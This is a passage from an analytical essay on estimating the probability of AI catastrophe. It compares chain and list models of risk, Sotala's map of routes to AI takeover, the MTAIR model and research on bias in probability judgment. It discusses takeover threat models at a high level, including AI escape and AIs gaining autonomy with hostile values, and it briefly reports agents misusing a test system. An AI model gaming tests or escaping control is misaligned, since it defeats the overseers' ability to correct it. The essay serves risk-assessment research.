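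Dung (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, points out that people who list ways to survive will probably miss some and so overestimate the risk, while those who list ways to be destroyed will also miss some and so underestimate it. He suggests using the first method for an upper limit and the second for a lower one. If the lower limit came out above the upper one, at least one estimate would be wrong.

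As an example of a missing story, Dung describes a world with many superhuman AIs, some or all misaligned, in which none can seize control because the others would stop it. In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accepted this as a fifth story and agreed that their estimates are upper limits in principle, but doubted that the overestimate is large. They argued that someone who lists the obvious reasons a friend might miss a party, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, will usually have included the real one. This comparison makes their method look more reliable than it is, because we have experience of friends missing parties but none of civilizations surviving superintelligence. A fifth story with a 20% chance of working if the others fail would cut every estimate in the table by a fifth.

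Dung's test is useful but hard to apply. The moderate optimist's upper limit of 6.25% is below Carlsmith's later estimate of more than 10%, so one person could not easily hold both. But Carlsmith's estimate includes the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and Cappelen and colleagues would count some forms of that as survival. The two figures can be compared only if they define catastrophe the same way and cover the same period.

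Two other critics think the numbers for the layers need more work, but in opposite directions. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, argues that conflicting goals need not lead to destruction, since countries have them and usually do not wipe each other out. AIs could also find power useful without being willing to do anything to get it, as Thorstad argued. Cappelen and colleagues replied that countries deter each other because their strength is comparable, which may not be true of people and superintelligent AIs. They also said they only needed to show that alignment is less likely, not prove that it will fail.

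Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that someone with no idea which outcome to expect should put the risk higher than it first appears, because of how the layers relate to each other. For example, an undecided person could give each of the four layers a 50% chance of working, which makes destruction 6.25% likely. But the model has five possible outcomes, since humanity is either saved by one of the layers or destroyed, and the same person could instead give all five equal weight, which makes destruction 20% likely.

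### Chain or list

Soares agrees with Cappelen's group on the arithmetic and shares many of their worries, but they differ over how many separate ways humanity could survive. Nearly all of Soares's conditions belong to one survival story, in which a careful organization aligns an AGI in time and uses it to protect everyone else. A permanent ban or a scientific barrier would make most of them unnecessary. In 2021 he said that most of his hope for survival came from having more time than he expected, which amounts to a temporary plateau.

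If bans and barriers have little chance, safety requires something close to Soares's chain. But a reader who thinks either is reasonably likely can reject that conclusion while agreeing with everything he says about alignment. To establish a 90% risk, Soares therefore has to show both that alignment is hard and that the other ways to avoid catastrophe are very unlikely to work.

Whether survival depends on a chain or a list also affects what people should do. If survival requires every condition in a chain to hold, improving one helps only a little. With four conditions at 60% each, raising one to 90% increases the chance that all of them hold from 13% to 19%. If any one story on a list is enough for survival, people can concentrate on the most promising one, but work on one story may damage another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a powerful AI in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A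 safety measure stops it, so nobody is alarmed enough to ban further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI defeats the same measure and destroys humanity.

They suggest preparing to use any accident that occurs to win support for a ban, but they do not recommend causing accidents or allowing them to happen. This plan depends on people reacting strongly to a disaster they survive, which Carlsmith expected and Soares did not.

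## Whether the routes are independent

Soares thinks safety requires many things to go right, while Kruel thought catastrophe required many things to happen. But as a commenter on *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* told Kruel, anyone can describe the same outcome as requiring many conditions to hold together or as reachable by any of several routes.

Suppose a catastrophe requires an AI to have hostile values (A) and to gain power, either through a takeoff (B) or through one dangerous skill (C). We can write this as a chain, "A and (B or C)", or as a list, "(A and B) or (A and C)". The two versions are true in the same circumstances, so rewriting one as the other doesn't change the danger.

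Treating the items on the list as independent can still produce a different answer from the chain. If each condition has an independent 50% chance, the chain gives 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5%. Each item on the list has a 25% chance, so treating the two as independent gives a total of 43.75%. That is too high because both items require A and therefore tend to fail together.

Wrongly assuming independence can also make a danger look too small. Suppose A, B and C are independent and each has a 50% chance. Then "(A and B) or C" has a 62.5% chance. It is equivalent to "(A or C) and (B or C)", but multiplying the 75% chances of the two brackets gives only 56.25%, because C appears in both. The right figure depends on which conditions the routes share.

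### Five routes and a shared condition

Five independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 4% chance of happening, would give an 18.5% chance that at least one happens. If the routes are not independent, that chance could be as low as 4%, if they always happen together, or as high as 20%, if no two can happen together.

Suppose all five routes need the same thing, such as an AI whose values conflict with ours. If the chance of such an AI is 20%, and each route then has an independent 20% chance of succeeding, each route still has a 4% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only 13.4%. If the shared condition has a 5% chance and each route then has an independent 80% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 5.0%.

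| How the routes are related | Chance of catastrophe | With one route blocked | With the shared condition half as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 18.5% | 15.1% | No shared condition |
| Shared condition 20% likely, each route then 20% | 13.4% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| Shared condition 5% likely, each route then 80% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |

In the middle row, completely blocking three of the five routes would reduce the risk to 7.2%, slightly higher than the risk after halving the chance of the shared condition. In the bottom row, blocking one route barely reduces the risk, because at least one of the other four will almost certainly work.

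This also affects how much refuting one route lowers the risk. In the middle row, finding a flaw in only one route leaves a risk of 11.8%, but showing that no AI will have hostile values eliminates the risk. Kruel's example of the closed supermarket works the same way.

One way to test whether the routes on a list are separate is to take each in turn and suppose that all the others have failed. In an online discussion, a skeptic asked someone who had published such a list how hard they had tried to do this, and whether the arguments were still compelling if Yudkowsky was wrong about intelligence explosions and the researcher Paul Christiano was wrong about AIs that seek influence. The other person replied that many of the arguments had been written with that case in mind, and the skeptic withdrew the question.

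The five-route example shows why it is worth asking whether the routes are independent. If they are, the last route still has a 4% chance of succeeding after the other four have failed. In the middle row, that chance falls to 1.9%, because four failures are evidence that the shared condition is false. In the bottom row, it falls below 0.01%.

### What the routes on Sotala's map share

To attack people on its own, an AI needs the capability, the autonomy and a reason. The alternatives Sotala maps all concern capability or autonomy.

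Suppose each of his nine sources of capability and nine ways to autonomy has an independent 20% chance of being open to an AI. Then there is an 87% chance that at least one source is open, an 87% chance that at least one way to autonomy is open, and a 75% chance of both. If the AI has an independent 10% chance of hostile values, the chance of catastrophe is 7.5%. Treating the 81 pairs of a source and a way to autonomy as independent routes, each with a 0.4% chance of catastrophe, would give 28%.

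With only one source of power and one way to autonomy, the risk would be 0.4%, so Sotala's lists make it almost 19 times as high. But adding a tenth item to each list would raise the risk only from 7.5% to 8.0%, while halving the chance of hostile values would cut it to 3.7%. The lists are therefore a good answer to people who doubt one particular source of power, but do little to answer those who doubt that AIs will have hostile values.

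The three requirements also affect each other. Sotala points out that an AI hiding from programmers who might switch it off is in a very different position from one whose makers trust it and help it take off, perhaps with the resources of a large corporation or a state. Voluntary release can therefore make dangerous capability more likely. Sotala also wrote in 2016 that an AI that had gradually acquired a great deal of power might later find a way to become much more powerful. So a gradual shift too small to be dangerous by itself could contribute to a catastrophe.

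Other connections reduce the risk. Developers might release an AI because they trust its values, and Sotala allows that they could be right. If developers are good judges of values, most AIs they release for this reason will be harmless. Such a release could then be likely without adding much to the chance of catastrophe.

Arguments about takeover also share the assumption that if AIs seized vast amounts of power, humans would be disempowered as a result. Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that this needs its own argument, and that writers have paid much less attention to it than to whether AIs might seize power. The assumption could fail if, as Barnett describes, powerful AIs traded with people and respected their property. Doubting it is an objection to every takeover route at once, but a weaker objection to Sotala's argument about lesser disasters, because a failed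 attack could kill ten million people and leave the survivors in charge.

### Disasters that do not need hostile AI

Some routes do not depend on the value claim. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts dangers by source: malicious use, competitive pressure to deploy unsafe systems, accidents in complex organizations, and rogue AIs. Only the last requires AIs to have goals of their own that conflict with ours.

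The table compares four kinds of disaster by what they require of the AI. Sotala's map deals with the one in the top row.

| Kind of disaster | Dangerous capability | Freedom from human control | Hostile values |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI attacks people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A well-meaning AI causes an accident | Yes | Often | No |
| Someone uses an AI as a weapon | Yes | No | No |
| People gradually lose control to AIs that do what their owners want | Yes | Yes | No |

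Suppose that four of the five routes in the earlier example need the shared condition, which is 20% likely, and that the fifth, misuse, has an independent 4% chance. The total risk rises from 13.4% to 15.3%. More importantly, ensuring that no AI ever had hostile values would now only reduce the risk to 4% instead of eliminating it.

Anyone who uses these additional routes to answer a critic has to support each one separately. Evidence that AIs deceive their makers is not evidence that companies will hand too much of the economy over to them, and it has little bearing on how many people want to commit mass murder.

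All four disasters still require very capable AI, so a technical barrier or an effective ban that stopped AI from reaching that level would prevent them all. They may also share causes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey, discusses misuse, misalignment and systemic risks separately, then covers race dynamics, accidents, indifference and collective action problems in their own part. A race between companies could make several of the disasters in the table more likely at once by leaving less time to test for hostile goals, add protection against misuse and notice growing dependence.

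### Chains inside the routes

Each route may also require several steps to all go right, as the LessWrong reader who criticized Sotala's 2016 posts argued. If an escape took ten steps, and each had an independent 90% chance of going smoothly, the whole attempt would succeed only 35% of the time.

Repeated attempts, which Sotala raised in his reply, do increase the chance that one succeeds. If each attempt had a 35% chance of success, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 73% of the time. But attempts by similar AIs are unlikely to be independent. A fault that stops one may stop them all, and a weakness in widely used security software could let several out.

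The reader had refused to consider that the AI might break down and the people running it might repair it and turn it back on. This was a mistake, because people who want a system to work usually fix it. OpenAI's staff did something similar in July 2026, when they repaired the test system that agents had been misusing and resumed the tests.

The reader also complained that Sotala ignored human responses, and this is harder to answer. The reader compared his posts to a martial arts demonstration in which the attacker throws one punch and stands frozen while the teacher shows off the right response.

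Every route leads to catastrophe only if people fail to stop it in time, so all the routes also depend on how well people respond. The person who defended the list of arguments during the pandemic suggested that, as a first approximation, society's response reduces every risk by the same proportion. If the response prevented half of the disasters on each route, the total risk would fall by about half, and the most dangerous route would still be the most dangerous. A risk that was important before accounting for the response would therefore probably still be important afterward.

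The skeptic wanted stronger evidence for any claim that one problem will decide humanity's whole future no matter how people respond once they see it coming. COVID-19 had made the skeptic slightly more optimistic, because democracies had proved willing to shut down their economies and essential services had held up better than expected. The other person drew the opposite conclusion from the many needless deaths.

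The assumption of an equal reduction is probably too simple. People would react much faster to an AI that was attacking hospitals than to companies slowly delegating more decisions to AI. If so, their response would reduce the sudden, visible dangers most, and the gradual ones would make up a larger share of the remaining risk.

### Blocking every route or fixing what they share

Sotala concluded in 2016 that controlling AI requires dealing with every pathway. This is sound advice if the routes have little in common, since blocking one of five independent routes only reduces the risk from 18.5% to 15.1%. If they share a condition, it makes sense to ask, before working through the list, how easily people could change that condition.

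One of Sotala's readers thought almost no single measure would stop every scenario. The only exceptions the reader could think of were destroying all computers, or building one friendly AI as soon as possible and putting it in charge. But a measure can be useful without eliminating the danger. In the earlier example, halving the chance of the shared condition reduced the risk more than blocking three routes did.

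Sotala cites a 2012 suggestion by the writer Gwern Branwen that governments could regulate AI through computer chips, because only a few centralized factories make the most important ones. If dangerous AI needs a lot of hardware, regulating those factories would affect takeoffs, misuse and gradual loss of control. But better software can quickly reduce the amount of hardware an AI needs, so such controls might delay the danger for a while and then stop working on every route at about the same time.

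Reliable methods for giving AIs good values are another target, and would do the most to prevent the scenarios on Sotala's map. The reader who looked for a universal fix also pointed out that inventing a method isn't enough, because every developer has to use it. Programmers know a lot about preventing computer viruses, but viruses are still common, partly because many people work at writing them. If forty projects each had an independent 95% chance of using a safety method properly, the chance that all of them did would be only 13%.

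Measures against separate routes can also conflict, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse*, which covers existential risks from human decisions and finds that no single strategy is enough. For instance, keeping the most powerful AI in a few hands makes it harder for terrorists to get, but makes it easier for those who control it to seize power.

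Asked about remedies in 2018, Sotala said they were hard to identify because so much depends on society and on how the technology turns out. If many corporations began to run their daily business with early forms of AGI, regulation might help, but only if lawmakers got many details of that scenario right. This is a practical reason to prefer shared fixes where they exist, since they depend less on guessing the right scenario.

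Relying on a shared fix is also risky because its failure would leave several routes open at once. Grossi makes a similar point about the layers of protection in Cappelen and colleagues' model. Cappelen and colleagues write that the challenges to each survival story are "structurally independent" of the challenges to the others. Grossi replies that if one layer fails whenever another does, a model with four layers may really have only two. If each layer has an even chance of working, having two layers instead of four would raise the chance of destruction from 6.25% to 25%.

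Cappelen and colleagues' method can allow for this, but people who give every layer 50% out of habit would miss it. Assuming independence therefore makes a list of routes to disaster look more dangerous than it is, and a list of protections look safer.

### The MTAIR model

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project tried to make the connections explicit. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes a map of the main hypotheses and disagreements in the debate. The map is based on a literature review, conversations with experts and an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The project built it in software that accepts probability estimates, so users can change one estimate and see how the rest of the map changes.

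A post from the project, *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence*, covers the part of the model where the paths end. It does not describe catastrophes in detail, because they could take so many forms. It models points of no return, after which an existential catastrophe is very likely. They have different requirements:

| Point of no return | Decisive advantage for one project or coalition | Misaligned AI | Society dependent on AI |
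|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI takes over | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| People use AI to take over, with disastrous aims | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| Many AIs pursue poor substitutes for what people want, and civilization slowly goes wrong | No | Yes | Probably |
| Many AIs that seek influence take power together | No | Yes | Probably |
| People use AI to compete so fiercely that they destroy most of what they value | No | Not required | Not required |

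Misaligned AI appears in three of the five rows, so better alignment would help with much of the danger but not all of it. The first two outcomes require a decisive advantage, and the other three can happen only if nobody has one.

This makes some routes alternatives to each other, so blocking one can increase the risk from others. Suppose there is a 30% chance that some project gains a decisive advantage, and that catastrophe is 40% likely if one does and 20% likely otherwise. The total risk is 12% plus 14%, or 26%. A treaty that made a decisive advantage impossible would reduce the total only to 20%, not 14%, because the futures that would have contained a dominant project would face the other dangers instead.

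The speed of economic growth after advanced AI arrives connects routes that otherwise look separate. In the model, faster growth gives the leading project a larger advantage over its rivals and makes society more likely to become dependent on AI. Faster progress in AI also leaves people less time to correct a misbehaving system. A planner who treated the routes as separate problems would underestimate the value of slowing down.

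The model includes two ways to correct course after advanced AI arrives. People could notice and fix dangerous behavior as it occurs, or early AI systems could help solve safety problems faster than they make AI more capable. This partly answers the 2016 complaint about defenders who don't adapt. But the modelers acknowledge that the section on loss of control ignores the possibility that people regain control after a temporary loss. The model also leaves out worlds in which some AIs are aligned and others are not, and it treats outcomes as more separate than they would be. With these gaps, it is more useful for finding conditions the routes share than for estimating the total risk.

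### Dependence in newer risk models

By September 2026, researchers had started to quantify particular dangers, mostly the use of AI in cyberattacks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the report of a workshop with 22 experts, says that most current models assume their parameters are independent, which is "rarely justified". An AI that is good at writing malicious software, for instance, is probably also good at helping it avoid detection.

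In a chain, ignoring this kind of connection makes the danger look smaller. Suppose an attack has two steps, and the next AI model is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled at hacking. Each step has a 90% chance of success if the model is skilled and 10% if it isn't, which averages to 50%. Treating the steps as independent would therefore give the attack a 25% chance of success. The correct figure is 41%, the average of 81% for a skilled model and 1% for an unskilled one.

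If either step were enough to do the damage, assuming independence would make the risk look too high instead of too low, at 75% rather than the correct 59%. The same careless assumption can therefore help both the chain objection and the many-routes argument. Carlsmith's conditional estimates avoid the problem. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* puts his premises into a software model and recommends probability distributions to show how uncertain each estimate is.

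The obvious remedy is to model the connections, but the number of possible connections grows faster than the number of parameters. Five parameters have ten pairs that might be related, and ten parameters have 45. Each connection needs its own estimate, and the workshop report warns that the uncertainty in these estimates may outweigh the benefit of adding them. It gives this as a good reason to keep models small.

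Fault trees help to find shared conditions even without probabilities. They do this through minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that are enough for disaster. On Sotala's map, each cut set consists of one of nine sources of capability, one of nine ways to autonomy, and hostile values, which makes 81 cut sets. Preventing hostile values would eliminate all of them, while preventing a single source of capability or way to autonomy, such as escape through technical weaknesses, would eliminate only nine.

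Adding misuse creates four more cut sets, because a malicious user with any one of the four crucial capabilities would be enough to cause a catastrophe. None of the four contains hostile AI values, so no single condition now appears in all 85 cut sets. A planner would need at least two measures to cover them all, such as one against hostile values and another against malicious users. The count doesn't measure probability, and the four misuse cut sets could carry more risk than the other 81 together.

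Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the chance of each event depends on others, can represent the connections between routes, and their users can update the estimates when new evidence arrives. But the number of probabilities needed can double with each yes-or-no factor an event depends on. An event with ten such factors needs up to 1,024, and experts have little data from which to estimate them.

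Standard Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops, so they model human responses poorly. A cyberattack prompts better defenses, attackers change their methods, and defenders respond again. The workshop report notes that most current models are snapshots of a likely attack against a fixed defense. The 2016 complaint about the frozen opponent therefore also applies to many of the newest models.

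Also, no model covers every scenario. The workshop's participants thought many current methods may give only a lower limit on the risk, because they add up only the scenarios that someone included. Assuming independence causes the opposite error by exaggerating the total for the routes on a list, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

The workshop report recommends using several models with different assumptions, since they may support the same action even if they give different estimates of the risk. The two versions of the five-route example with a shared condition put the risk at 13.4% and 5.0%, but in both, halving the chance of that condition reduces the risk more than blocking one route does. Planners who assumed that the routes were independent would not consider that measure, because their model would have no shared condition to change.

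## How people misjudge chains and lists of events

A risk model needs probabilities as well as AND and OR gates, and for AI those probabilities mostly come from judgment. For more than fifty years, psychologists have tested how people judge combinations of events. Their experiments support Sotala's complaint about single stories, but they also give reasons to be careful with long lists of routes.

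### Why a detailed story seems likely

In the best-known experiment, from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a fictional woman called Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. That answer cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

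Some psychologists think the students were answering a different question, since "probable" can mean "plausible" in everyday speech. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments is hard to explain this way. Students chose a sequence of colors and won $25 if it appeared when the experimenters rolled a die with four green faces and two red ones. One sequence was another with an extra green roll added at the front, so the longer one could never appear without the shorter one. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, apparently because the extra green made it look more typical of the die.

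Expertise does not reliably prevent this mistake. In one version of the Linda question, only 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made it. But when practicing doctors ranked a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood, an average of 91% put a rare symptom combined with a common one above the rare symptom alone.

In the experiments closest to the AI debate, Tversky and Kahneman asked people for forecasts. In 1982, they asked 245 students about a flood, and 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, about diplomacy and oil. Half of each group judged how likely an event was, and the other half judged how likely the same event was together with a possible cause.

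| Event in 1983 | Added cause | Estimate for the event alone | Estimate for the event and the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood drowns more than 1,000 people in North America | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Russia invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |

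Nobody saw both versions, so no single forecaster contradicted themselves. Reading about the invasion may also have suggested a way for relations to break down that the other group had not thought of. But a break in relations has to be at least as likely as a break plus an invasion, so at least one of the two groups was wrong, though the experiment does not show which.

Drawing on this research, Yudkowsky urged readers in *Burdensome Details* (2007) to treat every added detail as a burden that makes a claim less likely. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, he asked them how many details their favorite futurists add to their predictions. His advice also applies to others who worry about AI risk. *AI 2027* is vivid partly because of its dates, its stolen model and its committee vote, and each of these makes the full story less probable.

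A skeptic can also mistake the probability of one takeover story for the probability of any takeover. If a story has ten details, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, the whole story has about an 11% chance of coming true, but a takeover could also happen with different details.

### Why people underestimate lists

Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who judge probabilities by imagining scenarios tend to rate an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, as more likely than an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. They cited an earlier experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel.

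Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of similar events. People judged the probability of the series to be too close to that of each event in it, so they overestimated chains, where every event must happen, and underestimated lists, where one is enough.

If 90% of the marbles in a bag are red, and someone draws seven times, putting the marble back each time, the chance of seven reds is 48%. If only 10% are red, the chance of at least one red in seven draws is 52%. The second gamble is slightly more likely to win, but anyone who thinks mainly about the 90% and the 10% will prefer the first.

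People seem to overestimate the probability of a chain of events even after experience with the separate events. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, found that this experience made people's estimates better reflect which chains were more likely, but the estimates were still too high.

People sometimes judge "A or B" less likely than A or B alone. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found this error to be very common in two studies, and showed that it did not come from reading "or" as "one but not both". People seemed to be averaging the two probabilities. If readers of Sotala's map do the same, his weaker entries could hurt his case. For example, the possibility that someone releases an AI because they think confining it is unethical can only add to the total risk, but a reader who averages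 may be less worried after reading it.

### What people forget when a branch is missing

A 1978 study of fault trees by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein comes closest to testing a map like Sotala's. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the results. The researchers showed students a fault tree of reasons why a car might fail to start, and asked how many of every 100 failures each branch caused. Some students saw the full tree, with six named branches and one for "all other problems". Others saw it without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief.

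Those who saw the shorter tree should have moved all the missing failures to "all other problems". The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Cause of failure (per 100) | 93 students, full tree | 29 students, short tree | 13 mechanics, full tree | 16 mechanics, short tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26 | 43 | 41 | 48 |
| Fuel system | 19 | 31 | 10 | 23 |
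| Other engine problems | 8 | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Starting system, ignition and mischief | 39 | Not shown | 38 | Not shown |
| All other problems | 8 | 14 | 6 | 22 |
| What "all other" should have been | | 47 | | 44 |

The students moved only about 6 of the missing 39 failures to "all other problems" and spread the rest among the listed causes. The mechanics moved about 16 of 38. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students, which seems a little harsh, but the mechanics did miss more than half of the failures they should have moved.

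Later studies found the same bias. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reported that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations and identified the ease with which causes come to mind as the broadest problem, since people have trouble allowing for causes they haven't been reminded of.

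This is the best experimental support for mapping many routes to catastrophe. In a follow-up, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. Someone who has heard only the classic takeover story is in a similar position, and will probably estimate a lower risk from AI than their own views about the missing routes imply.

The same bias affects the maps. Barrett and Baum's tree has boxes for "other" ways to build a seed AI, and Sotala's list of crucial capabilities ends with "something else". Readers will tend to give these catch-all entries too little weight, and the people who wrote them may do the same. Slovic and colleagues list several disasters that experts failed to foresee. For example, the designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realize that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls.

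The car study is limited because it compared people's answers with other people's answers, not with records of why cars fail to start. The two sets of answers are inconsistent, but the full tree could have led people to exaggerate the causes it named.

### How a list can inflate the risk

*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Describing the same event in more detail, which the paper called unpacking, usually makes it seem more likely. For example, people give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", although both phrases describe the same event.

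Participants might have taken the longer description as a hint that the researchers thought it important. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The researchers hadn't chosen the digit, so it couldn't be a hint from them, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

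Unpacking the alternatives to an event, however, makes the event seem less likely. So Sotala's map should raise readers' estimates of the risk, and the survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues should lower them, even if readers learn nothing new from either.

Suppose a reader puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, then studies a list of four routes to one. They give each route a 5% chance, treat the routes as independent, and get a total of 18.5%. The reader may have overlooked some routes at first, in which case the new figure is better. Or 5% may simply be the smallest number that felt reasonable for each route. We can't tell which from the increase alone. The increase is more credible if the reader can name a route they had not considered and a reason to think it could happen.

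Slovic and colleagues argue that merely discussing an unlikely danger can make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence, because people can then imagine it more easily. Their example is recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Leading researchers in the field raised the possibility that newly created organisms might cause contamination. They soon regretted it, because frightening scenarios got the most publicity and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

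Unpacking an event into parts does not always have the same effect on estimates, so a standard discount cannot correct for it. In experiments that Idson, Krantz and colleagues describe in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, the estimates for the parts sometimes added up to less than the estimate for the whole.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Bar-Hillel found that people overestimate the probability that every event in a chain will happen. Yudkowsky thinks a common way of analyzing chains leads people to underestimate it. They list many stages that must all happen before an outcome, give each a moderate probability, multiply the probabilities, and get a tiny number. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

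His main example is an August 2015 forecast in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver named six stages, from the early "free-for-all" to the "endgame", and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. Those chances multiply to less than 2%.

By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied that Trump had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75%. On this account, Silver's mistake was to estimate the later stages without considering that a candidate who had passed the earlier ones would probably be stronger than he seemed at the start.

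A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that in August there was a 10% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, who would have a 90% chance of passing each of six stages, and a 90% chance that he was a weak one, who would have a 30% chance at each. His overall chance of passing the first stage was then 36%. Using 36% for every stage gives a 0.2% chance of passing all six, but the correct figure is 5.4%, about 25 times as high. Once he had passed four stages, his chance of passing the last two would be 74%.

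A forecaster could therefore have given Trump a 5% chance in August and still agreed with the markets in March. *Multiple stage fallacy* accepts that Silver's low estimate may have been reasonable when he made it, since Trump's nomination surprised many people. But the Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* argues that forecasters could have recognized Trump as a serious contender by January 2016 at the latest, and that Silver's site, FiveThirtyEight, had committed itself to the wrong approach with the six stages.

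Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work, meaning that people frozen after death will one day be revived. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman objected that he had not been looking for reasons to say no, since he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up. He thought going through the stages makes people consider each step and protects them from the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting plans to go more smoothly than they do. He also pointed out that two failures are weak evidence of how well the method usually works.

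Kaufman is right that the method is sound as long as each probability assumes that the earlier stages have happened. His questions about cryonics asked for conditional probabilities, as Carlsmith's six premises do. The errors come from the numbers people put in, or from listing stages that the outcome does not need. But people can write "given the earlier stages" beside a number without imagining a world in which those stages have happened. The results can also vary widely. Before Kaufman collected estimates for cryonics, people who worked through its possible problems had arrived at odds from 1:4 to 1:435.

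*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) applies the criticism to AI, arguing that splitting an AI takeover into stages and multiplying their probabilities gives systematically low answers. Bar-Hillel's participants made the opposite error, but they judged a chain as a whole, without multiplying. Someone who finds a takeover story convincing may likewise overestimate its probability. Someone who splits the same story into ten stages and is unwilling to give any of them more than 90% can get at most 35%, even if every stage is nearly certain.

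The same error can affect people's judgments of both chains and lists. Some psychologists think that people reason about probability correctly but make random mistakes in recalling or counting cases, which pushes their estimates toward 50%. If someone misclassifies 5% of cases in each direction, an event with a true chance of 1% will seem to have a chance of about 6%, and one with a true chance of 99% will seem to have about 94%.

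| Ten independent events | True chance | Chance calculated from the mistaken estimates |
|---|---|---|
| All ten must happen, each 99% likely | 90% | 54% |
| Any one is enough, each 1% likely | 10% | 46% |

The true chances differ by a factor of nine, but making the same small mistake about every event brings the estimates close together. Listing everything that catastrophe requires, as Kruel does, makes catastrophe look too unlikely, and listing many remote routes to it makes it look too likely.

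### Making better estimates

People do better when they break a problem into parts in the right way. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. 65% gave the second group a higher figure, which is impossible. When students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, the error rate fell to 31%. It fell to 25% when the question asked for numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% with both changes.

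An estimator could use the same approach for AI by imagining 1,000 worlds like ours and estimating in how many of them developers build an AI able to cause a catastrophe, in how many of those the AI gains autonomy, and so on. The benefit might be smaller than in the health survey because nobody can count such worlds, but the approach still makes it harder to rate the whole story as more likely than one of its parts.

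When judging a step in a chain, the estimator should imagine that the earlier steps have happened and ask what else would probably be true. If an AI has already escaped and done a trillion dollars of damage, its makers' safeguards have failed, and it is probably more capable than they thought. People may also be more frightened and better organized. When judging a route in a list, the estimator should suppose that the other routes have failed. In both cases it is better to calculate the total than to guess it.

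Changing the number of parts also helps, as when Carlsmith reduced his six premises to three. If an estimate falls every time someone splits a step in two, or rises every time someone splits a route in two, part of the answer comes from the method. Having different people estimate the short and long versions is a better test than having one person do both, and Fischhoff and colleagues discovered the problem with their fault trees this way.

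Estimating both the risk and its absence is the most useful check, but only if the estimator starts once from the ways to catastrophe and once from the ways to survive, as Dung suggested, and gives both sides about the same amount of detail. Tversky and Koehler found that when people judge just two possibilities, such as catastrophe and no catastrophe, their answers normally add up to 100%, so simply asking for the opposite figure will reveal nothing.

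If the estimated chances of catastrophe and survival are 40% and 80%, they add up to 120%, so they contain at least 20 percentage points of error. Taking 10 points off each would hide the problem. It would be better to check both lists for routes that cannot happen together, numbers that are only placeholders, and anything that belongs under "other".

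## How the map was received and where experts now place the risk

Sotala ended his chapter by saying that it was still necessary to assess how plausible each route was and how best to prevent it. Few researchers used the map directly. Several developed their own scenarios, and in August 2020 three of them asked specialists which scenarios they considered most likely.

### The first readers

One reader of Sotala's 2016 posts asked for a matching map of the ways AI could improve the world. Sotala suggested that his earlier survey with Yampolskiy could serve as one, since it lists proposed safety measures and any of them might succeed. This only partly meets the request, because avoiding disaster is not the same as improving the world. Cappelen and colleagues' survival stories, nine years later, have the same limit.

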